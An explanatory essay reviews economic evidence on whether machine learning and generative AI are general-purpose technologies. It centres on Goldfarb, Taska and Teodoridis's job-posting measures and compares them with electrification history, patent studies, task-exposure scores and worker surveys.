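# Florenta Teodoridis's job-posting evidence and the debate over AI as a general-purpose technology

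## What is a general-purpose technology, and why is it hard to recognise early?

A general-purpose technology is an invention that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that enables innovation in those industries. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Economists credit these few technologies with long stretches of growth, but have generally identified them decades after the fact. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) asked whether one could be identified while it is still spreading and firms are still deciding how to respond. They examined the skills that American employers listed in online job postings from 2010 to 2019. Their leading candidate was machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data.

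Florenta Teodoridis is an associate professor of management at the University of Southern California. USC Marshall's profile page, *Florenta Teodoridis*, lists the economics of innovation and science among her main interests. Avi Goldfarb teaches at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Bledi Taska worked at Burning Glass, the labour-market data firm that supplied the job postings.

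### Why these technologies get too little investment

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) introduced the term to economics in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* They start from the idea that such a technology is rarely a finished product. An electric motor does little for a cloth maker until somebody designs a loom, and eventually a whole mill, around it. The industries that do this designing are the application sectors, and their designs are complementary innovations.

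A general-purpose technology develops in a loop. A university or a producing industry first shows that the core technology works and can sell. Application sectors then develop uses for it. Those uses enlarge its market, which gives producers more reason to improve it, and the improvements make further uses worth developing. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, this loop repeatedly raises what an economy can produce, whereas an ordinary invention raises it once, after which extra capital and labour bring diminishing returns.

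Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has two kinds of actor. A producer chooses the quality of the core technology, *z*, and each application sector *a* chooses how far to develop its own technology, *T*ₐ. The central assumption is that *z* and *T*ₐ are complements, meaning that a sector gains more from another step in *T*ₐ when *z* is higher (the cross-derivative of the sector's return with respect to *z* and *T*ₐ is positive). A better core therefore leads every sector to invest more, which leads the producer to raise *z* again. This continues until neither side wants to change its choice, given the other's. Because of two spillovers, they stop too early.

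One spillover runs between the producer of the core technology and its users. Whoever improves the technology pays the full cost but collects only part of the benefit, since users keep the rest. Users' innovations benefit producers in the same way. A firm that works out how to build a factory around electric motors creates business for motor makers but has no claim on their profits.

The other spillover is among the users. If one industry's innovations lead the producer to build a better motor, every other industry that uses motors benefits too, but the first industry has no reason to count that benefit when it sets its research budget.

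Suppose a better motor would cost its maker $100 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of five industries, or $150 million in all. If the maker can capture only half of that value through its prices, it would earn $75 million, less than the development cost, so it doesn't develop the motor. Now suppose any one industry could persuade the maker to go ahead by spending $20 million to redesign its factories, which would increase its orders for motors. The five industries together would keep $75 million of the benefit, but each would keep only $15 million, so none of them spends the $20 million.

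The parties could in principle solve this problem by bargaining, but a producer would have to reach an agreement with firms in dozens of industries, and many of those firms do not yet know that they will use the technology.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that managers benefit from recognising a general-purpose technology early because its spillovers affect which strategy is sensible. They say a firm facing such a technology should work with universities, suppliers and even competitors, and should plan for a long wait. A firm that does the same with an ordinary technology may give away its advantage.

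### A definition that is easy to stretch

Most later tests use the criteria from Bresnahan's handbook survey, *General Purpose Technologies* (2010). A technology qualifies if it is widely used, can keep improving technically, and enables innovation in application sectors. The last condition best separates general-purpose technologies from products that are merely popular. It is also the hardest to observe, because the innovations occur in other industries and most have not happened yet.

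None of the conditions has a threshold, and Jovanovic and Rousseau observed in a 2005 review that most technologies meet each of them to some degree. The list of proposed general-purpose technologies has grown as a result. By the late 1990s it included lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering, which led David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, to worry that the concept was being applied too broadly. More recent candidates include blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing. Goldfarb and colleagues complain that the case for these generally rests on widespread interest alone, without examining the other two conditions.

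### Electricity

Electricity shows why the gains come late. It was first used for street lighting and street railways. Its large effect on productivity came from factories, about forty years after they first installed electric motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change through the reports of engineers and factory managers who lived through it.

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant.

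Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. During the 1890s, some manufacturers switched to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A few went further and adopted "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

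Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a unit of output, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of total cost. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines and was usually somewhat more expensive to install, but it let manufacturers put machines anywhere. They could arrange them in the order of the work and run overhead cranes through the space that the shafts had occupied. A summary of manufacturers' reports from 1901 put the gain from electric driving at 20 to 30 percent more output, often with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the firms' own estimates and are probably somewhat high, but even a third of that gain would be worth far more than the saving on coal.

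The effects of electrification took a long time to appear in national statistics. Electric motors accounted for less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899, a quarter in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. Productivity growth accelerated later still. David and Wright found that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if they shared a common cause.

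David and Wright blame the delay partly on the price of power, which did not fall substantially until after 1914, and largely on the factories that already stood. A multi-storey mill full of working shafts was not worth scrapping for a better layout. Firms could not fully use unit drive until they built new plants in the 1920s, often on a single floor.

David and Wright credit the surge of the 1920s only partly to electrification. They also point to an upheaval in the American labour market, where mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before, and employers reorganised work in response. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from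 its spread. Electricity seems to have made the American surge possible under particular conditions, and other countries could electrify without repeating it.

Electrification shows why a general-purpose technology can be hard to recognise early. In 1909, a quarter of a century after the first electric motors in factories, even an economist with perfect statistics would have found that steam was still the main source of factory power and that manufacturing productivity was growing slowly. Devine reproduces an index of output per unit of capital that fell from 100 in 1879 to 59 in 1909 and kept falling for another decade.

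### What inventors cannot know

*Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) explains why the people closest to a technology often cannot foresee its future before it shows up in the statistics. An inventor knows what is technically possible in one field, but whether the invention will prove general depends on what people in other fields go on to invent, and they may not yet know what that will be.

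He puts this in a small model. Inventing *A* costs *r* and brings a return of *V(A)* by itself. If someone else invents *B*, which works well with *A*, the combination creates an extra value *V(A,B)*, of which *A*'s inventor receives a share λ. Before *B* exists, the inventor can only attach a probability *k* to finding such a partner. The expected profit from inventing *A* is then

*V(A)* − *r* + λ*k* *V(A,B)*.

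If *V(A)* is 90, *r* is 100, *V(A,B)* is 60 and λ is one half, an inventor certain of *B* expects a profit of 20 and goes ahead. If *k*, the probability of *B*, is only 0.2, the inventor expects a loss of 4, and *A* may never appear. Once one of the two inventions is on the market, others can examine it and judge what would go with it, so the probability rises. Bresnahan takes his examples from the computer industry, and he argues that useful knowledge of other people's future inventions was typically scarce in office automation. On this account, even a better analyst could not identify a general-purpose technology early, because much of the necessary information doesn't exist until the application sectors develop their own inventions.

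### Patents as evidence

Researchers who wanted a systematic test have looked for later inventions that build on a technology, and patents are the richest source of this evidence. A patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations from many fields are some evidence that an invention is general.

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, took this approach to nearly three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999, focusing on the 780 most cited. Their main measure, generality, is one minus the sum of the squares of each patent class's share of the citations a patent receives. A patent whose citations all come from one class scores 0, and one whose citations are spread evenly over ten classes scores 0.9. They also measured how fast patenting grew in the citing classes and how long citations took to arrive, because they expected a general-purpose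 technology to spread slowly.

The measures picked out different technologies. Patents that scored high on generality were mostly in chemicals, while those with fast growth in the citing classes were almost all in computing and communications. Long citation lags pointed to older, slower-moving fields such as packaging. Hall and Trajtenberg conceded that the measures "clearly give contradictory messages when taken separately", and that it was not obvious how to combine them. Part of the problem was that the patent office divides chemistry into many classes that amount to one large field, so a chemical patent can look general even if only other chemical patents cite it.

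Of the 780 patents, 20 scored high on several measures at once, and 18 of those concerned information and communication technology. They called this a qualified success, which seems fair. But it looked like a success because everyone already believed that computing was the general-purpose technology of the period.

An earlier study rejected the hypothesis that electricity, the standard example, was a general-purpose technology. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s and counted citations to them from 1976 to 2002. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) replied that productivity effects call for other methods, and reported a clear effect on energy productivity in Swedish industries that put electricity to several uses. In *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, Petralia (2017) inferred from such results that either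 no technology meets the criteria or the measures are wrong. He favoured the second explanation, and found that electricity does qualify on patent data that do not depend on later citations.

Citations also take years to build up, which is a drawback when studying a new technology. Hall and Trajtenberg describe a 1976 Siemens patent on computer architecture that received almost no citations until it expired in 1994 and then gathered more than 200. That case is extreme, but Goldfarb and colleagues report that citation counts less than about a decade old mean little, and that four of the five earlier patent studies relied on them.

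Patent data also have problems that waiting does not fix. Many technologies match no patent class, and the American patent office treats AI as a collection of patents spread across many classes. Firms also file patents for strategic reasons, as semiconductor companies did from the mid-1980s to fend off lawsuits, and this inflates the counts in the same industries suspected of producing general-purpose technologies. The most serious problem is that patents are evidence of invention but not of adoption, and wide use is the first requirement in the definition. A hospital that buys diagnostic software and reorganises a department around it does not show up in patent records.

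The same hospital may well have advertised for someone who could run the software. Job postings appeal to Goldfarb and colleagues because employers name the skills they want before the work begins, whereas a patent takes about three years from application to grant. But there is no independent measure of how general a technology is against which to check either source, so Goldfarb and colleagues rank technologies against one another without declaring any of them a general-purpose technology.

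## How did Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis test machine learning, and what did they find?

Goldfarb and colleagues counted how often American employers asked for each of 21 emerging technologies, noted the employers' industries, and separated research jobs from the rest. In 2019 machine learning was the only technology in their main ranking to reach the top five on all four measures. But they left five closely related data technologies out of that ranking, and one of them, data science, scored higher than machine learning on every measure.

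### The postings

Burning Glass gathered the postings from more than 40,000 online job boards and removed duplicates. The data contain 202,049,236 American postings from January 2010 to October 2019, and the company describes them as nearly every job advertised online in that period. Jobs that require more skills than average are somewhat overrepresented. Burning Glass tagged each posting with skills from a list of 17,422 and grouped the skills into 644 clusters. A posting counts towards machine learning if it lists at least one skill from the machine-learning cluster, and it can count towards several technologies.

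Goldfarb and colleagues chose their technologies from the "hype cycle" lists of emerging technologies published by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. From the lists for 1995 to 2019, they kept the 21 technologies that also appear among Burning Glass's skills. This excluded phones, tablets and drones, which are obvious candidates but too broad to match to a skill. As a check, they collected the technologies that had appeared on the covers of *Science* and *Nature* between 2000 and 2015, and all but fracking were already on their list.

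A research posting lists at least one skill from four clusters: research methodology, laboratory research, medical research and clinical research. These 4,269,779 postings make up about 2 percent of the total. An AstraZeneca advertisement for data scientists in cancer research qualifies, while a Salesforce advertisement for a product manager who knows machine learning does not.

Goldfarb and colleagues relied on skills instead of job titles partly to exclude market research, but this does not always work. One of their examples of a virtual-reality research posting is for a vice president at the lender Synchrony Financial, with skills that include focus groups and consumer research. They also accept that they miss some research jobs, but expect this to affect all technologies about equally. That seems doubtful, since three of the four skill clusters describe laboratory or medical work, and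 an engineer who designs a new robot arm may need none of those skills. The definition probably captures a larger share of research jobs in gene editing than in cloud computing. Its effect on machine learning is hard to guess, because both drug companies and software firms use the technology.

### The four measures

Goldfarb and colleagues measure wide use by how evenly a technology's job postings spread across industries. They measure ongoing improvement by the number of research postings and the share of the technology's postings that are for research. They treat these as necessary but not sufficient signs of improvement, since a researcher may use a technology without improving it. They measure innovation in application sectors by how evenly the research postings alone spread across industries. If banks, hospitals and car makers all want researchers who know machine learning, they are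 probably trying to invent something with it.

The measure of evenness is the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. For *n* industries with values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and mean *x̄*, it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

The sum includes the gaps between all pairs of industries, counting each pair in both orders. Suppose four industries each post 100 jobs, and 40 of the 400 postings list a given technology. If each industry has 10 of those postings, every gap is zero and so is *G*. If the industries have 22, 10, 6 and 2, the gaps add up to 128, and dividing by 2 × 16 × 10 = 320 gives a *G* of 0.40. If one industry has all 40, *G* is 0.75, which is the maximum for four industries. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of industries grows.

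Counts and percentages give the same answer here only because the four industries are the same size. Goldfarb and colleagues describe their input as percentages, which most naturally means the share of each industry's postings that ask for the technology. Their figures support this reading. The raw counts for 20 broad sectors in their appendix would give a Gini of about 0.61 for business intelligence (software for reporting on a firm's own operations), but they report 0.42, using the finer three-digit level of the North American industry classification. With percentages, a small industry has as much weight as a large one, so a technology doesn't look concentrated merely because software and consulting firms post a lot of jobs.

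The Gini partly reflects how many postings a technology has, which is a drawback for young technologies. Quantum computing had 11 research postings in 2010, so those postings could have reached at most 11 industries, however general the technology may turn out to be. This also makes the four measures less independent than they look. Many postings also lack an industry. The sector counts for machine learning in 2019 add up to 108,938 of its 152,002 postings, so more than a quarter did not count toward its measured spread.

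### The ranking

The main ranking has 16 technologies. These are the results for six of them in 2019, with ranks in brackets. A lower Gini means a wider spread and a better rank.

| Technology | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5) | 19,772 (1) | 13.0% (4) | 0.60 (1) |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3) | 11,274 (2) | 1.9% (13) | 0.63 (2) |
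| Robotics | 0.57 (2) | 6,405 (3) | 6.1% (7) | 0.64 (3) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1) | 6,354 (4) | 1.6% (14) | 0.74 (5) |
| Blockchain | 0.77 (9) | 524 (11) | 3.3% (11) | 0.89 (9) |
| CRISPR gene editing | 0.95 (15) | 2,609 (5) | 71.1% (1) | 0.90 (11) |

Machine learning stands out more for research than for wide use. Employers posted almost four times as many jobs in cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), but far fewer of those were for research. Telecommunications postings were the most widely spread overall, but its research postings were more concentrated than those of machine learning, cloud computing or robotics. One measure is not enough, because most postings for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, are for research but come from very few industries.

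Goldfarb and colleagues have no formula for combining the measures. They give particular weight to the spread of research postings, since innovation in application sectors is the most distinctive criterion. Machine learning scores highest on that measure, but it leads cloud computing by only 0.03 and robotics by only 0.04. They therefore leave open the possibility that cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications are also general-purpose technologies. They are more sceptical about 3D printing, nanotechnology, blockchain and the internet of things (everyday devices with network connections), at least in their current form.

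The same test on 2010 data would not have singled out machine learning, and telecommunications was the only plausible candidate for a general-purpose technology. Machine learning had 7,255 postings that year and a Gini of 0.78, which put it seventh of the 14 technologies that had any postings. It already ranked third on each of the research measures, but it had only 989 research postings, compared with 4,044 for telecommunications, and a research Gini of 0.86, compared with 0.67.

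Goldfarb and colleagues attribute the change to deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Its commercial promise became clear in 2012, when it did well in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. By 2019 machine-learning postings had grown about twentyfold, even though the data for that year stop in October. Machine learning kept its connection with research as it moved into ordinary business, and the research share of its postings slipped only from 13.6 to 13.0 percent. In robotics, that share fell from 10.8 to 6.1 percent as the technology spread.

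The method can therefore detect a technology while it is spreading, but not before. Quantum computing ranked last for overall spread in 2019, and Goldfarb and colleagues warn that it may simply be too young. Job postings mentioning it had risen from 95 to 6,436, but this growth is hard to interpret because almost three-quarters of the 2019 postings also mention the internet of things. One example is an IBM consulting job in security strategy. Much of the increase may come from a few employers who list every new technology they sell.

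### One technology or six?

Gartner's categories overlap, so Goldfarb and colleagues checked which technologies appear in the same postings. Six often do: machine learning, data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing (software that handles human language). In 2019, 54 percent of postings for natural language processing also mentioned machine learning, as did 36 percent of those for data science. Only 9 percent of robotics postings mentioned machine learning, though the two fields seem related.

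Employers may be using different names for the same tools, replacing an older technology with a newer one, or combining tools that work well together. The postings do not show which. Goldfarb and colleagues use machine learning to represent all six technologies in the main ranking and report the other five separately. They chose machine learning because, of the six, economists most often propose it as a general-purpose technology.

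If all 21 technologies are ranked together, machine learning falls to ninth for overall spread, second for research postings, sixth for research share and fourth for research spread. Data science had 26,527 research postings, a research share of 14.1 percent, and Ginis of 0.56 for all postings and 0.55 for research. Business intelligence had the widest overall spread, with a Gini of 0.42, and data mining had the widest research spread, with a Gini of 0.51. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the cluster is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology, and that it makes little sense to assess machine learning alone. They compare the cluster to nineteenth-century machine tools, where several related inventions also advanced together.

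Some economists would not count a cluster of technologies as a general-purpose technology. In a 2005 history, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar required "a single, recognisable generic technology", and found 24 technologies, including the wheel and the printing press, that met this and their other criteria. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fail this requirement, partly because researchers don't agree on what counts as a large language model.

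This seems too strict. People can disagree about borderline cases and still recognise a technology, and Rogers and Luccioni themselves offer a usable definition of language models. Electricity, which is on the list of 24, includes generators, transmission lines, motors and lamps. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, the economists who set the requirement, write in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2016) that these technologies evolve and that anyone identifying them must accept uncertainty about marginal cases. Vannuccini and Prytkova, in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2021), prefer to drop the label and treat AI as a "large technical system", historians' term for a network of interdependent parts, such as the power grid.

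A better objection is that Goldfarb and colleagues have no firm rule for where the cluster ends. They include business intelligence but exclude cloud computing, although only 4.4 percent of business-intelligence postings mentioned machine learning in 2019, compared with 4.9 percent of cloud-computing postings. Business intelligence was also already widespread in 2010, with a Gini of 0.48, before deep learning had any commercial importance. Adding older and broader technologies to a candidate can make almost anything look general.

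The case for the cluster does not depend on business intelligence, since data science and data mining score well on all four measures. But nearly two-thirds of data-science postings do not mention machine learning. One of these, for a human-resources analyst at Fluke Networks, lists Excel among the required skills. The technology that had spread so widely by 2019 may have been business data analysis in general, of which machine learning was a growing part.

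### The test against patents

Goldfarb and colleagues checked their measures against a method that uses patents but doesn't depend on later citations. Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, rates a technology on three indicators: how fast its patents grow in number, the range of products and processes that use it, and how often patents combine it with other technologies. He traces the range of uses by searching the text of all available patents for the technology's vocabulary. He tried the indicators on computing and communications as well as electricity, and his dataset, *GPT Indicators* (2020), covers every American patent class since 1920.

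Most of the 21 technologies have no patent class of their own, so Goldfarb and colleagues searched Google Patents for the names of the skills. With this approach, they could reproduce only part of Petralia's method. For each technology, they counted the patents granted each year and the patent classes those patents fell into. They dropped polymer science because its only keyword was too generic, which left 20 technologies.

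Technologies with a wider spread of postings had more patents in the same year. A Gini coefficient 0.1 lower was associated with about 44 percent more patents. Technologies with more research postings, or a wider spread of them, also had more patents and more patent classes. But a research share of postings 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 42 percent fewer patents.

Goldfarb and colleagues write that they had no expectation about the direction of this last correlation. This seems to conflict with their view that a disproportionate share of research postings is a sign that a technology can keep improving. In a March 2021 draft, they called the negative result an exception to the expected pattern and suggested that technologies with very high research shares, other than machine learning, tend to be weak in other respects. If so, a high research share often indicates a specialised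 technology, and machine learning's fourth place on that measure should be given little weight.

They also tested whether postings predict patents five years later, controlling for the number of patents or patent classes the technology already had. All four measures predicted the number of patents, though a higher research share again predicted fewer. Only the spread of research postings predicted the number of patent classes, which is closer to a measure of generality than the number of patents is. That relationship also held over four years but disappeared over six.

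The statistical basis for these predictions is thin. The regressions cover 20 technologies over five years, but that is far from 100 independent cases, because a technology with many patents in one year usually has many in the next. The 2022 working paper groups observations by year when it estimates the margin of error. This allows for shocks that affect all technologies in the same year, but not for each technology's similarity from one year to the next.

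The study changed before Goldfarb and colleagues published it in *Research Policy* in 2023. The 2021 and 2022 drafts give identical rankings for 2019 but different tests against patents. The 2021 draft used 16 technologies, included the growth rate of patents as a third indicator, and grouped observations by technology. Overall spread predicted all three indicators, while research spread predicted none at the usual level of significance. Research spread did predict patents and patent classes for technologies with fewer than 20 patents in 2010, where an early signal would be most useful, but only a few technologies were in that group. Job postings probably contain some early information about patenting, but the results depend too much on the choice of regression to support a firm conclusion about which of the four measures captures it.

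### A ranking without a threshold

Patent methods also produce only rankings, so a closer match with patents would not settle whether machine learning is a general-purpose technology. The closest thing to a benchmark in the data is telecommunications, which Petralia and others had already classed as one. Research postings for machine learning in 2019 were more widely spread than those for telecommunications in either 2010 or 2019. Goldfarb and colleagues caution against drawing a bold conclusion from this, because telecommunications was probably already more mature in 2010 than machine learning was in 2019.

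Postings from the early years of an established general-purpose technology would be a better standard, but the data begin too late for the internet, let alone electricity. Recent postings would not help identify either one, because employers stop listing a skill once they can take it for granted, as they now do with email. A decline in postings for machine learning could therefore mean that firms had lost interest in it or that nearly everyone had learned to use it.

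## Do publications, patents and work tasks point the same way?

Publications and work tasks both suggest that AI has unusually broad uses. Patents granted up to 2014 are weaker evidence, because most concerned computing and more were in robotics than in machine learning. None of these sources shows much about complementary innovation in the industries that use AI.

### Methods of invention

A method of invention is a tool or technique that makes research itself more productive. The idea comes from Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn in the 1950s. The breeding technique behind hybrid corn gave breeders a way to develop new varieties for many different places, and later for other crops.

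A general-purpose technology becomes part of what its users make or do, as electric motors became part of factories. A method of invention changes how people find new things, and it need not be part of what they find, as when chemists use a microscope to discover a drug. One technology can be both. Lenses were sold as spectacles, but they also made microscopes and telescopes possible, which opened up new fields of science.

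Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, proposed that deep learning could be both a general-purpose technology and a research tool. They compared it with three other kinds of technology. Factory robots that repeat a programmed movement are neither. Robots that respond to their surroundings, such as self-driving cars, could become a general-purpose technology but do little for research. Algorithms for analysing brain scans transformed neuroscience but have few uses outside it. If deep learning is both, they expect it to affect growth more than an ordinary general-purpose technology would, because it would also speed up invention in the industries that adopt it.

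Their main example is Atomwise, a start-up that trains neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. Much research involves searching through many possibilities that are expensive to test, and good predictions reduce the number of tests. But no drug found this way had reached the market when they wrote. They also warned that prediction is not understanding. A neural network might find the double helix in X-ray data on DNA, but a person would probably still have to notice that the structure suggests how heredity works. In a comment published with the chapter, the economist Matthew Mitchell added that machine learning might be as useful for imitation as for invention, because it finds and exploits what already works.

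### Publications and patents

To test their proposal, Cockburn and colleagues collected 95,840 AI publications from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 American patents from 1990 to 2014. They used keywords to sort both into three branches of AI. Symbolic systems represent problems as symbols and manipulate those symbols by logical rules. Robotics covers machines that sense and respond to their environment. Learning covers neural networks and similar methods that improve with data.

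Learning made up 61 percent of the publications, robotics 22 percent and symbolic systems 12 percent. In the seven years after 2009, learning papers outside computer science more than doubled, to just under half of all AI publications. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of learning papers grew by 258 percent in neuroscience, 133 percent in biology and 123 percent in medicine, but by only 18 percent in computer science. One would expect this pattern from a research tool spreading beyond the field that invented it.

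The contrast with robotics is less clear than Cockburn and colleagues imply. Their table covers eleven fields outside computer science, and in one of them, telecommunications, robotics papers fell by 39 percent. Telecommunications had supplied about two-thirds of the robotics papers in those fields, probably because the keyword list includes sensor networks under robotics. In the other ten fields combined, robotics papers grew by 144 percent and learning papers by 79 percent. Learning still added about four times as many papers as robotics, but robotics was also spreading into other sciences.

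The keywords also put natural language processing under symbolic systems and computer vision under robotics, although deep learning later had prominent successes in both. A paper that applied neural networks to language could count as symbolic, or drop out of the sample if it matched keywords from both branches. The publication counts therefore probably understate the amount of research on learning.

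Robotics, however, led in AI patents with 40 percent, followed by symbolic systems with 29 percent and learning with 28 percent. Robotics was still ahead in 2014, though learning patents had begun to accelerate. About 71 percent of AI patents were in one category, computer hardware and software, so the patents are weak evidence of innovation in other fields.

Cockburn and colleagues expected learning patents to catch up, since patents take years to examine. Publications and patents also come from different groups, as academics wrote about 86 percent of the publications and private organisations received 91 percent of the patents. A hospital researcher who uses a neural network to study scans has good reason to publish the result but may have nothing to patent. By 2019 employers were posting three times as many research jobs in machine learning as in robotics, so the older patent data may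 reflect an earlier stage.

### Research on AI and research with AI

Research on machine learning, such as designing a better neural network, is evidence that the technology can keep improving. When a biologist uses a neural network to study proteins, that is research with machine learning, and it is evidence that the technology is a method of invention or that application sectors are innovating.

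Job postings do not distinguish research that improves machine learning from research that only uses it, so Goldfarb and colleagues treat a large number of research postings as a necessary but not sufficient sign of ongoing improvement. They compare machine learning to the microscope, which many researchers use without improving it.

A technology may not even need many research postings to keep improving, since a few producers can improve it for everyone while advertising few research jobs. In telecommunications, only 1.6 percent of postings in 2019 were for research. Whether researchers improve the technology or only use it matters less for the spread of research postings across industries, because innovation in application sectors only requires them to use it.

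Publications separate the two kinds of research a little better, because a paper in a medical journal is more likely to use machine learning than to improve it. But the division is rough, because machine-learning researchers present much of their work at conferences, and a sample of journal articles and books can easily miss that work.

### What language models could do at work

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) started from the work people do instead of the research they publish. The title is a pun on general-purpose technologies and the "generative pre-trained transformers" that OpenAI builds. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI, which had a stake in the answer.

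They measured exposure. A task is exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and sorted them into three groups:

- no exposure
- exposure to the language model alone, E1
- exposure only with additional software, E2

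Eloundou and colleagues rated a large sample of tasks and more general work activities themselves, and hired people who had previously reviewed model outputs for OpenAI to rate others. Separately, they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate every task. They then calculated three scores for each occupation, where E1 and E2 are shares of its tasks:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose an occupation has 20 equally important tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for 3 of them, and with additional software it could do so for 8 more. Then α is 3/20 = 0.15, β is (3 + 4)/20 = 0.35, and ζ is 11/20 = 0.55. These values are close to the averages under GPT-4's ratings, which were 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55.

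Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in those with at least half exposed. The 19 percent figure depends heavily on how one counts the additional software. According to the human ratings, only 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but 49 percent did if all the possible software counted in full.

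Eloundou and colleagues mainly test whether language models could be pervasive, and they cite the job-posting study as a similar approach. They also claim some evidence of complementary innovation, because counting additional software raises average exposure by 0.32 in the human ratings and 0.42 in GPT-4's (the gap between α and ζ). But this gap shows only that the raters could imagine useful software, not that anyone had built it or that a firm had reorganised its work to use it.

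The ratings are also uncertain. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on 81 percent of tasks about whether a language model alone was enough. But each judged it enough for only about 15 percent of tasks, and two raters choosing at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22, though it was much higher, at 0.65, when tasks that needed additional software also counted. Few of the human raters had worked in the occupations they were judging.

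Eloundou and colleagues also rated the models of early 2023, before AI agents could carry out long programming jobs by themselves. The same exercise would probably find more exposure today. But exposure means only that AI could be used for a task, and years can pass before anyone uses it.

### What workers actually use it for

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) directly measured workers' use of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content and includes language models. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed a total of 13,920 American workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for.

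They then compared the answers with several exposure scores, including the one from Eloundou and colleagues. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy often used it more.

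Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent used it in only one out of six. Use did not exceed 70 percent for any task. This supports Eloundou and colleagues on breadth, but people who do nearly the same work differ greatly in whether they use AI, and task scores cannot explain why.

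### Is generative AI already general-purpose?

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compared generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. The electric dynamo prompted further inventions and kept improving, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive. They concluded that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. The 2026 version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, is more cautious and mostly calls the evidence "suggestive".

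Their case is strongest on ongoing improvement. They report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. They also find that the price per unit of computing power fell by about 98 percent between a 2007 graphics chip, the type of processor that runs most AI, and a 2024 one. They don't rely on test scores alone, because a developer can raise those by spending more on computing. Their evidence also measures improvement more directly than a count of research jobs does.

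Baily and colleagues offer weaker evidence on complementary innovation. Their examples include ChatGPT, which gave ordinary users a simple way to talk to OpenAI's models, and the programming tools GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Most of their examples come from AI developers or other software companies, not from application sectors. They do mention agents that handle health-care paperwork and AI that helps configure production lines, but they give little sense of how common these are.

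Bresnahan has been more reserved about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects*, Bresnahan (2021) found large-scale use in two areas: user interfaces and systems that match consumers with products. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) describes the early commercial uses as narrow but extremely profitable. They succeeded where firms did not first need a "digital transformation", roughly, rebuilding their operations around software and data. He argues that AI will need new innovations to become general-purpose, and that every path to that goal requires this transformation.

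Baily and colleagues accept much of this. They cite the 2024 paper and call it an open question whether the necessary reorganisation will happen. The disagreement is mostly about whether potential is enough to call AI a general-purpose technology. Worker surveys show that use has broadened since the early applications Bresnahan described. But an analyst who uses AI to write the same report faster is much like the Taftville mill, which installed an electric motor and kept its old shafts. Generative AI already looks general-purpose in its breadth and rate of improvement, but there is still little evidence that application sectors are redesigning their work around it.

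### Is AI already a method of invention?

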